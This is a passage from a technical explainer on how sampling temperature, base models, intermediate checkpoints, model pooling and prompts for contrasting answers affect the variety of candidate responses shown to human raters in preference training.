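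Biased raters can make an unusual response rarer than it would be if they had never seen it. With a reference probability of 0.01, incident reports that no rater compared would stay at 1% if the reward model treated them like any other story. After 3,200 comparisons with biased raters, ideal training would reduce them to 0.5% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to about one story in 100,000 at $\beta = 0.05$. A large advantage in quality can outweigh the bias. At $\beta = 0.5$, incident reports that are truly 2 points better would still rise from 1% to 21%, compared with 36% under unbiased raters. Under these assumptions, showing incident reports to biased raters makes them more common only if their true advantage exceeds 0.35 points, which means unbiased raters would choose them more than about 59% of the time.

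## Raising the temperature and sampling from base models

The easiest way to vary a candidate set is to sample the same model at a higher temperature, which only requires changing a setting. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a dataset with five candidates per prompt, two of which come from one Qwen model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But a higher temperature adds the least variety to collapsed models, which need it most, and it can ruin a long response before making it very different.

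### Why a collapsed model barely responds to temperature

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the temperature formula from the first section, written with scores in place of probabilities. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the sum cancels and the odds depend only on the gap between their scores:

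$$\frac{p_T(b)}{p_T(a)} = e^{-(z_a - z_b)/T}.$$

Sampling at temperature 2 therefore halves every gap. If $b$ trails $a$ by 2 nats (the unit for these gaps when using natural logarithms), its odds rise from 0.14 to 0.37. If it trails by 14 nats, its odds rise from 0.0000008 to 0.0009, so it still turns up only about once in 1,100 tries.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. Across their tasks, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

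The same model described the distribution correctly when asked for the probabilities in a single answer, giving 70% and 30%. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.52 when it sampled. Telling the model about its bias or asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. So the model has information about the alternatives that repeated sampling doesn't reveal.

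In a test with survey questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.069 nats of entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question added 0.417. These tasks are an extreme case, because a single token determines the answer. A story has hundreds of tokens, and a higher temperature will change many of them. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, note that such changes mostly affect the wording rather than the meaning. For example, a bear might share his honey with a hare instead of a rabbit.

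### What a higher temperature costs in long text

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including the bad ones. Suppose that at each step of a story, a model assigns a probability of 91% to its most likely token, 1% to each of nine good alternatives, and one in a hundred million to each of 10,000 unsuitable tokens. Suppose also that a single unsuitable token derails the story.

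| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine good alternatives | Unsuitable tokens | 500-token stories left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% | 9% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 82% | 17% | 0.19% | 38% |
| 1.35 | 75% | 24% | 0.96% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% | Fewer than one in 10 million |

At a temperature of 1.35 the model still picks the most likely token three times in four, yet almost every story derails. A 1% chance of derailment per token leaves $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of 500-token stories intact. These numbers are too pessimistic for real models, which can recover from an odd word and at many steps have fewer plausible errors to make. But the risk still compounds with length, so a temperature that works for one-line answers can wreck a story.

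Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the problem to two faults in models' probabilities, which they studied in 14 models. One is the shape of the distribution: a sharp peak over a few good tokens, followed by a long tail that mixes good and bad ones. They prove a limit for an idealised case in which probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next and every good token ranks above every bad one. If nearly all outputs must be valid, then at any temperature

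$$\text{diversity} \le e^{-mc}.$$

Diversity here is the effective number of valid outputs that the model produces, as a fraction of all valid outputs. $m$ is the number of steps with more than one good continuation, and $c$ approaches $\ln 2$ as the permitted share of invalid outputs approaches zero. In that limit, each such step cuts diversity by about half, so ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth.

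The other fault is that models rank some bad tokens above good ones. Developers often combine a high temperature with a cutoff that discards low-ranked tokens, but this only separates good tokens from bad if all the good ones rank higher. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 model try each possible next token in a story and complete the text, and an AI judge then marked which completions were valid. Bad tokens appeared near the top of the ranking, while some good ones were tens of thousands of places down, so no cutoff could keep all the good tokens without admitting many bad ones.

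To measure how much variety ordinary sampling loses, one experiment restricted the first two tokens of each response to those a judge had approved. The average difference in meaning between responses was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied greatly between prompts, but it suggests that the model's distribution contains good alternatives that ordinary sampling misses. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. Raising the temperature also doesn't steadily widen the range of values that responses express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares it with two other ways of generating candidates.

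### What base models offer

If tuning caused much of the narrowing, developers can sample from the base model, which has not been tuned. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. On average, the base model's ten responses fell into 8.13 groups with different meanings, and the tuned model's into 2.58. A reward model rated the base responses lower in quality, with an average score of 1.28 compared with 7.62 for the tuned ones.

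Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same trade-off in stories by Olmo 3, a family of open models. In a set of 16 stories for one prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and the two finished tuned models about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Base models are therefore a promising source of candidates, but not if their stories are used unfiltered. If a candidate set pairs a random story from a base model with a random one from a tuned model, the rater will usually choose the tuned model's story because it is better written, and the comparison will show little about whether an unusual form is welcome. Before raters start work, somebody has to find the few base model stories that are both unusual and good.

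Base models' answers aren't perfectly spread out either. Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on five sampling tasks. The base models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned models. But every base model did badly on the two hardest tasks, which asked for uneven distributions over five options.

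### Getting usable answers from a base model

A base model continues documents, so an instruction alone may not produce an answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three base models survey questions with numbered options. In every set of questions, the models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar answer format and excludes these results from its analysis of values. A developer who took the results at face value would have concluded that base models are less varied than tuned ones.

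The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several finished examples and stops where the next answer should begin. For the bear story, a developer could lay out the text like an anthology, with three writing prompts as headings, each followed by a story, and then the bear prompt as the last heading. The model will most likely continue with a story about a bear. The developer cuts the text where the model starts a new heading and discards any output that isn't a story.

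In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) used three examples to generate training data with Llama 3.1 70B. The average similarity between two school mathematics problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the instruction-tuned model, even though they sampled the base model at a lower temperature. When they generated posts for 20 online newsgroups, the base model covered 19 of the groups in 500 attempts, while the tuned model covered at most 14.

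Examples in the prompt can also reduce variety. On a coding task, the base model's outputs resembled one another more than the tuned model's did (0.468 against 0.389), because it had copied phrases from the examples. Similarly, if the prompt contains three stories about friendship, the model will probably write another one. It makes sense to use examples that differ in form and to change them for each sample.

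Simple instructions can be enough for short, recognisable forms. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked for four-line poems and kept sampling until they had 20 of the right length. They found 70-billion-parameter models much better at this than smaller ones.

### Base and tuned models on tasks that reward unpredictability

West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it. In one task, each model repeatedly picked a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly. All four tuned versions favoured 7, and the version tuned by Meta chose it most of the time. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the base model repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. The tuned models typically avoided repeats altogether, as people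 do when they try to look random.

The models also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the probabilities of their next move and counter the most likely one, so a predictable player would lose badly. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model's win percentage minus its loss percentage was −15.0. The best tuned version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, scored −21.3, and Meta's tuned version scored −50.1. In a hiding game with the same kind of opponent, the base model scored 51.0 and the same supervised fine-tuned version was again the best tuned one, at 6.2. Perfectly random hiding would score 71.4.

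The poetry experiment is the most relevant to choosing candidate responses. West and Potts took five poems on each of four topics from the base model and from two tuned models, and people compared them in pairs for originality, pleasantness or preference. There were 12 contests, with 60 comparisons in each. One of the base model's poems about coffee deals with adenosine and receptors in the brain, while the tuned models' poems printed beside it both begin with the aroma.

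| Model | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Most preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 4 of 4 topics | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned by Meta | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuned with the Tülu 3 recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so most of them ranked below most of the others. But the base model also wrote the favourite poem on one of the four topics, a rate close to the one in three expected if the three models had been equally good. Four topics are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a source whose average response is poor and whose best response can compete.

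Raters did not tend to prefer the more original poems. The average rank correlation with preference was −0.08 for originality and 0.34 for pleasantness. A reward model fitted to such judgments would learn to favour pleasant poems.

### Whether the variety survives once quality counts

A model that writes random characters never repeats itself, so a count of differences says little unless the outputs are also good. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only outputs that were both valid and distinct. They used 108 open-ended programming tasks, which gave the format of the input and left the model to decide what the program should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs were the same if they gave the same outputs. With $K = 32$ programs for each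 task, the basic measure is

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{K}.$$

The base models were more diverse than the tuned ones by measures that ignored validity, but every kind of tuning raised effective diversity, which takes validity into account. The same happened with 100 creative writing prompts, although an AI judge had to score both the quality and the similarity of the stories.

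An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 stories. The base model writes 8 good ones, of which 7 are distinct, and the tuned model writes 28 good ones, of which 12 are distinct. The tuned model gives the developer more distinct good stories, but a larger share of the base model's good stories are distinct. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern among tuned models. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than supervised models did, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones overall.

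The better measure for candidate sets depends on how many samples a developer can generate and whether they can be filtered. A developer limited to 32 samples and no filtering should prefer the tuned model. But generating text costs little compared with human judgment, so a developer can draw several hundred stories from a base model and show raters only the good ones. Variety among the good stories then matters more than the yield per sample. This works only if the filter recognises good stories that are unusual, and an automatic judge that favours conventional writing might discard the incident reports along with the gibberish.

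Some of a base model's variety consists of errors, and the share depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues compared how much diversity tuning removed among all outputs and among correct outputs. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained among correct responses, so tuning had narrowed the good answers too. On one set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent narrowing came from wrong answers disappearing. Stories have no answer key, so the same comparison for them would depend on someone's taste.

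Measures of diversity also disagree because some track wording and others track meaning. In the Olmo 3 stories, a score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one of the tuned models, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model used more varied wording to tell a narrower range of stories. Shypula and colleagues also found that tuning increased variety of wording in creative writing. Vocabulary scores are therefore of little use to a developer looking for unusual kinds of story.

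A third approach asks whether a model is as varied as people are. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared four small instruction-tuned models with human survey answers and with human solutions to programming problems. It used the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{expected similarity of two model responses}}{\text{expected similarity of two human responses}}.$$

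A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. On the surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two Qwen models more varied than the human programmers and two Gemma models less varied.

Tuned models can therefore be more or less varied than people, depending on the task. But the human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python code, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may be mistakes. Matching human variety is also a different aim from finding rare good responses, since a model could be as varied as people overall and still never write a story as incident reports.

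### Between the base model and the finished one

Developers can also sample from an intermediate checkpoint, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained at each training stage in two versions of Olmo 3, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
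|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Going back to the supervised checkpoint nearly doubles the diversity for Instruct but gains nothing for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost diversity early because its supervised data came from only two teacher models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think checkpoint, and its supervised training, which used data from more sources, recovered some diversity. A developer should therefore measure each checkpoint's diversity before relying on it.

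In BARE, the method of Zhu and colleagues, a base model writes a draft from three examples, and a tuned model then revises it, with instructions to keep the idea and improve qualities such as realism and correctness. They tested it by training a small model on 1,000 generated mathematics problems. The small model then solved about 18% of a standard set of problems when a tuned Llama model had written the training data, 22% when the base model had written it, and 30% when the tuned model had revised the base model's drafts. When GPT-4o revised the drafts, the small model solved 36%. With fiction, unlike mathematics problems, the revising model might treat an odd form as a mistake and turn the incident reports into an ordinary story, so its instructions would have to protect the form as well as the idea.

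BACo, introduced by Wang and colleagues, combines the models within a single response. At each word, a simple rule decides which of them writes next. In the best version, the tuned model writes punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model takes over when it is uncertain, meaning that its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\max_{y}\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid \text{text so far}) < \gamma.$$

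Raising $\gamma$ makes the base model generate more of the text. The base model contributes most near the beginning, where a story usually takes its form. Four expert annotators judged BACo's responses more creative than the tuned model's on 79.6% of prompts in one dataset and 61.8% in another, and rated them higher in quality. Using the same rule to switch between two tuned models helped little, which suggests that the gain came from the base model.

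BACo's advantage may not be general. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (August 2026) ran BACo on story prompts with four pairs of models. Its output was more varied than the tuned model's by some measures and less varied by others. Their own method uses BACo only to prepare training data. They generated 12,000 responses to 4,000 writing prompts, put markers around the passages that came from the base model, and fine-tuned the tuned model on these responses. The new model inserts the markers itself and changes its style between them, so developers don't have to run two models at once.

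Annotators found its stories more creative than the original tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons. They disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues used automatic scores instead. For the Llama 3.1 version, a reward model for writing gave higher scores than before, but an AI judge rated the stories less relevant to their prompts (3.39 against 3.99 out of 5). A model like this could supply candidates that depart from the usual pattern and still read well, although raters might reject some for not following the request.

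Of these sources, only supervised checkpoints are well established for producing candidates for human comparison. For base models, the closest case is the first batch of Anthropic's data. Zhu and colleagues used BARE to make training data, and Wang and colleagues used BACo to generate text. People compared responses from BACo, CreativeInstruct and West and Potts's base model, but these experiments used the choices to evaluate the responses, not to train a model. Sahu and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Samuel, Chang and Iyyer that builds preference pairs from base and tuned models to increase diversity, but their description doesn't include human raters.

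## Pooling several models, or asking one model for contrasting answers

A base model, its checkpoints and its finished version all reflect one developer's data and choices. For more variety, many preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3-Preference, include responses from different developers' models. The reasoning is that tuning may narrow the range of each model's answers but still leave different models with different answers. If one model usually writes bear stories about friendship and another usually writes them about hibernation, a rater who sees one from each can choose between two distinct stories.

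How much a second model helps depends on whether the two favourites differ. If models $A$ and $B$ each write one response to a prompt $x$, the chance that both responses are of the same kind is

$$\sum_k \pi_A(k \mid x)\,\pi_B(k \mid x),$$

where $k$ runs over the kinds of response. Suppose model $A$ writes friendship stories 90% of the time. Two stories from $A$ are then both about friendship 81% of the time. If $B$ writes hibernation stories 90% of the time, and each model writes the other's favourite 5% of the time, a story from each will match only about 9% of the time. But if $B$ also writes friendship stories 90% of the time, the figure is back to 81%, and the second model has added nothing.

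### How similar different models' answers are

In practice, different models often favour the same responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. They used a temperature of 1 and cut off the least likely tokens. An embedding model then converted each response into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

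The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses from a single model were only somewhat more alike, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had a similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used several of the same phrases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

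The absolute scores are hard to interpret because any two stories about a bear share a subject, so their embeddings will be more alike than those of a story and a recipe. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random from the whole collection, but they describe this only as a guide to the scale, because most such pairs answer different questions. A better baseline would be the similarity between different people's answers to the same question, which they didn't measure. Comparing the similarity between models with the similarity within one model is more informative, and it suggests that changing the model adds only a little variety.

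Another of their measures is more favourable to pooling. For each question, they counted how many models had written the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses. The count could be as low as 1 if every model had its own distinctive answer, and would be about 22 of the 25 models if they were interchangeable. The average was about 8, so the models' responses overlap a great deal but still differ from model to model.

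The best-known example in the paper is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 responses form two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the evidence with 15 models and 12 topics. It notes that the original prompt probably asked for a metaphor "involving" time rather than "about" time. In a check on this one topic, "involving" made the pooled responses modestly more varied, with no comparable change in the variety within each model. A small change in wording can affect how much variety pooling adds.

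Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why the models converge. They suggest that developers may use overlapping training data or train on other models' output. If so, the number of companies whose models are in a pool is a poor measure of its variety, because a model trained on another's output may tend to give the same answers.

### When several models do better than one

A pool can still help if different models are varied on different prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models from four families: Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma. They asked each model to list all the answers it could think of and collected 50 answers per prompt. They then removed answers that meant the same as an earlier one, and a reward model gave each remaining answer a quality score from 1 to 10. Their measure, diversity coverage, is

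$$\text{coverage}(x, A) = \frac{1}{10 \times 50} \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{distinct}(A)} \text{quality}(x, a),$$

where $A$ is the set of 50 answers to the prompt $x$. A perfect score requires 50 different answers, all of the highest quality.

No model gave the most diverse answers on all 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. For 30% of the prompts, no model beat all the others by at least 5%. Among the rest, more than five models each won at least 5% of the prompts. The best single model had a coverage of 23.8% overall, and choosing the best model for each prompt would have raised that to 33.0%. None of the five commercial models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, dominated the others either.

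Liu and colleagues then asked how many models the 50 answers should come from. They tested this on only ten prompts, so small differences mean little.

| Number of models sharing the 50 answers | Coverage with the best models for each prompt | Coverage with models chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 24.3% |
| 18 | 24.3% | 24.3% |

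When developers don't know which model suits a prompt, spreading the answers over ten models helps a little. Knowing which model to use helps far more, and after two well-chosen models, adding others only replaces answers from better models. But finding the best model by exhaustive search requires generating and scoring answers from all 18. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a router, to predict the best model from the prompt alone. The router raised coverage from 23.8% to 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain. Exhaustive search may still be practical for a preference dataset, since it needs no human judgments.

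High coverage doesn't necessarily make a model a good source of candidates, because a large number of answers can make up for low quality. The single model with the highest coverage was one of the smallest, an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers per prompt, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10. Its 32-billion-parameter relative gave 30.4 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.3, and its coverage was almost the same, at 23.2%. Raters see only two to four responses per prompt, so the larger model would probably be the better source. The quality scores are also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response and found that reward models agreed less well with the average human rating when the responses were of similar quality, which is when a developer most needs to tell them apart.

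### Values that many people prefer and models seldom express

Similarity scores don't measure whether anybody wants the missing responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, addresses this by comparing what people choose with what models write. It uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy), and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, personal freedom and a say in public decisions).

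These values can affect the answer to an ordinary request. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement might want a reply that draws on faith, or one that says healing takes time.

The Meta researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, help with writing or a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One was Llama 3.3 70B's default response. The researchers selected the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one that was balanced. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest dealt with gender roles or individualism.

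Within every country, preferences varied widely along both dimensions. The distributions were similar across countries, probably because the prompts were not political. A developer therefore couldn't capture this variety just by making one version of a model per country.

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, sampled 20 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response leaned further towards one pole than the balanced response did. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart. Only 41% of participants scored within the range the models covered. The models varied a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

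The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default response. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where picking at random would give 25%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually shared its values with one of the other three responses, which gave that side two options out of four. With the default included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values. The survey shows that many people want something other than the default some of the time. The default's popularity is consistent with a typicality bias among raters, but it may simply have been the better answer in many cases.

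The researchers counted how often a set of four responses from one model included at least one that expressed a given value. They chose four because preference datasets seldom show raters more. At a temperature of 1, an average of 15% of sets across models included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. These shares did not rise steadily with temperature, so changing it did not solve the problem. If the chance of a traditional response were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean that about one response in 25 was traditional. A developer would then need 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting at least one.

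### Asking one model for contrasting responses

As an alternative, the researchers had one model write all four responses at once, with a short instruction that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction didn't name any of the values. Average coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling, which means that including one kind of response in a candidate set makes similar ones less likely. With independent sampling, the first response doesn't affect the probabilities of the second. When the model writes a set in one go, the earlier responses are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

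When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" in four separate samples, every reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested working for just five minutes, and one said that life isn't all about productivity.

Negative correlation alone cannot explain the rise in coverage. If the model wrote traditional responses as often as before for each prompt but spread them evenly, so that no set of four contained two unless every set already had one, the benefit would be greatest for prompts where a quarter of responses are traditional. For those prompts, four independent samples include at least one traditional response 68% of the time, and even spreading would guarantee one, which is an improvement by a factor of 1.46. Spreading alone could therefore raise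 coverage from 15% to at most 22% for traditional values, and from 30% to at most 44% for survival values, so the instruction must also have made these responses more common. If a model writes incident reports only once in 10,000 stories, avoiding repetition among four stories will hardly ever produce one, and the prompt has to make the model more likely to write them.

### What models learned from three kinds of candidate set

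To test whether better coverage leads to better learning, the researchers used PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked with 21 models and rated the responses. PRISM encouraged conversations about values, and the paper describes it as the most diverse open preference dataset of its time. If pooling models were enough to capture differences in values, those differences should appear in PRISM.

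The researchers made three versions of the data from the same opening prompts. One had four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one kept PRISM's original responses from the 21 models, and one had sets of contrasting responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together. GPT-4o, rather than the original human participants, chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and the researchers repeated this for all four values.

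They then trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to follow these choices, using four methods. The simplest put ten prompts with their chosen responses into the model's instructions. Another fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. The remaining two added either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) after fine-tuning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Finally, GPT-4o compared each trained model with its original version on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on the value in question. These are the results for DPO:

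| Value to learn | Model size | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, contrasting responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
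| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

With fine-tuning, contrasting responses from one model worked better than independent responses from 21 models in every comparison. The paper summarises the fine-tuned models' win rates as close to chance with independent responses and around 70% to 90% with contrasting ones, but for secular-rational values the three fine-tuning methods reached only 55% to 70% with contrasting responses. Putting examples in the instructions worked much less well than fine-tuning for most values. In one case (survival values with the smaller model), contrasting examples did worse than examples from the 21 models, at 42.8% against 49.4%.

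Pooling models also helped somewhat. For the two values that models seldom express, fine-tuning on responses from 21 models gave a higher win rate than fine-tuning on independent samples from one model in 11 of 12 comparisons, with gains of about 2 to 16 points. Pooling therefore helped most where coverage was worst, but it helped much less than asking one model for contrasting answers did.

How the researchers handled ties helps explain the weak results with independent samples. GPT-4o could call a tie when two responses expressed a value equally, and if several responses shared the top score, the researchers chose one arbitrarily. Four nearly identical replies therefore produced nearly random labels. No training method can learn a preference for traditional values from such labels, however large the dataset.

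### How far the result extends

GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and evaluated the trained models, so any quirk in how it judged traditional values affected both steps. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, its accuracy was 85.8% for traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival against self-expression. The researchers argue that these errors don't undermine the comparison, because they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences at all, and with independent samples it mostly could not. This argument defends the negative result well but is weaker for the high win rates, since a model can match GPT-4o's preferences without giving people the kind of answer they want.

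The printed examples suggest one way this could happen. Asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, two of the models that had learned secular-rational values from contrasting sets opened with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and "From a scientific perspective". Models that write several viewpoints together often label them, and the trained models seem to have learned to do the same. Such a label could lead a judge to find secular-rational values in an answer even if the rest of it had hardly changed.

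Another problem with the GRPO results is that the researchers chose the KL penalty separately for each run. They did this because, with independent samples, the models tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The penalty was often 0.4 for independent samples and 0.1 or less for contrasting ones, and a stronger penalty would by itself lower the win rate. The DPO comparison is fairer because $\beta$ was 0.05 in nearly every case.

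A more basic limit is that the experiment measured values, which the instruction had asked the model to vary. The researchers acknowledge a related limit, calling their positive result "comparatively weaker" than the negative one because they would ideally have shown improvements for many kinds of preference. The two dimensions leave out much of what people disagree about. The researchers note that contrasting sets often varied in ways that fit neither dimension, as in the replies about procrastination, but offer this only as partial reassurance.

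Diversity of values is also different from originality in style or plot. A model asked for four bear stories with diverse values might write about loyalty to the family, independence, storing food for the winter and welcoming a stranger. All four stories could have the same narrator and the same happy ending. A developer who wants stories written as incident reports would have to ask for differences in form, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether raters' choices would teach a model to use those forms. Its one judge consistently applied a single value, whereas readers of fiction disagree with one another.

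### The Community Alignment dataset

The same team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries. In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four responses. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The team asked annotators for their personal opinion and told them to disregard what the company or other people might value.

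Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. In the first turn of each conversation, there were three contrasting responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were contrasting. Only the first-turn design lets raters choose between an unusual response and the one the model would normally give. The model was also instructed to make each response self-contained and to avoid openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", which should prevent the labelling seen in the experiment.

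The dataset is also useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that a third of readers love. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so the two can look the same.

Because a single model wrote every response, the dataset lacks the variety that different model families would provide. A style that Llama never uses will not appear, whatever values the responses express. The annotators are not fully representative either. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education. They leave it to future work to test whether models trained on these human choices better serve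 people with different values, which would be the most direct test of the dataset.

### Lists, step-by-step sampling and verbalized sampling

Asking for diverse values is one of several ways to get a varied set from a single model. They all replace independent sampling, in which the probability of a set is $\prod_i \pi(y_i \mid x)$, with a process in which each response depends on the earlier ones:

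$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

These methods need no access to the model's probabilities, so they also work with commercial models. Sometimes they are the only option. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that users can't change the temperature of the commercial models it tested when reasoning mode is on.

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with two ways of asking one model for varied answers. In enumeration, the model lists several responses in a single call, but it may produce fewer than the developer wants. In iterative sampling, the developer calls the model once per response and includes all earlier responses in the prompt. This lets the developer control the number of responses, but the calls have to run one after another.

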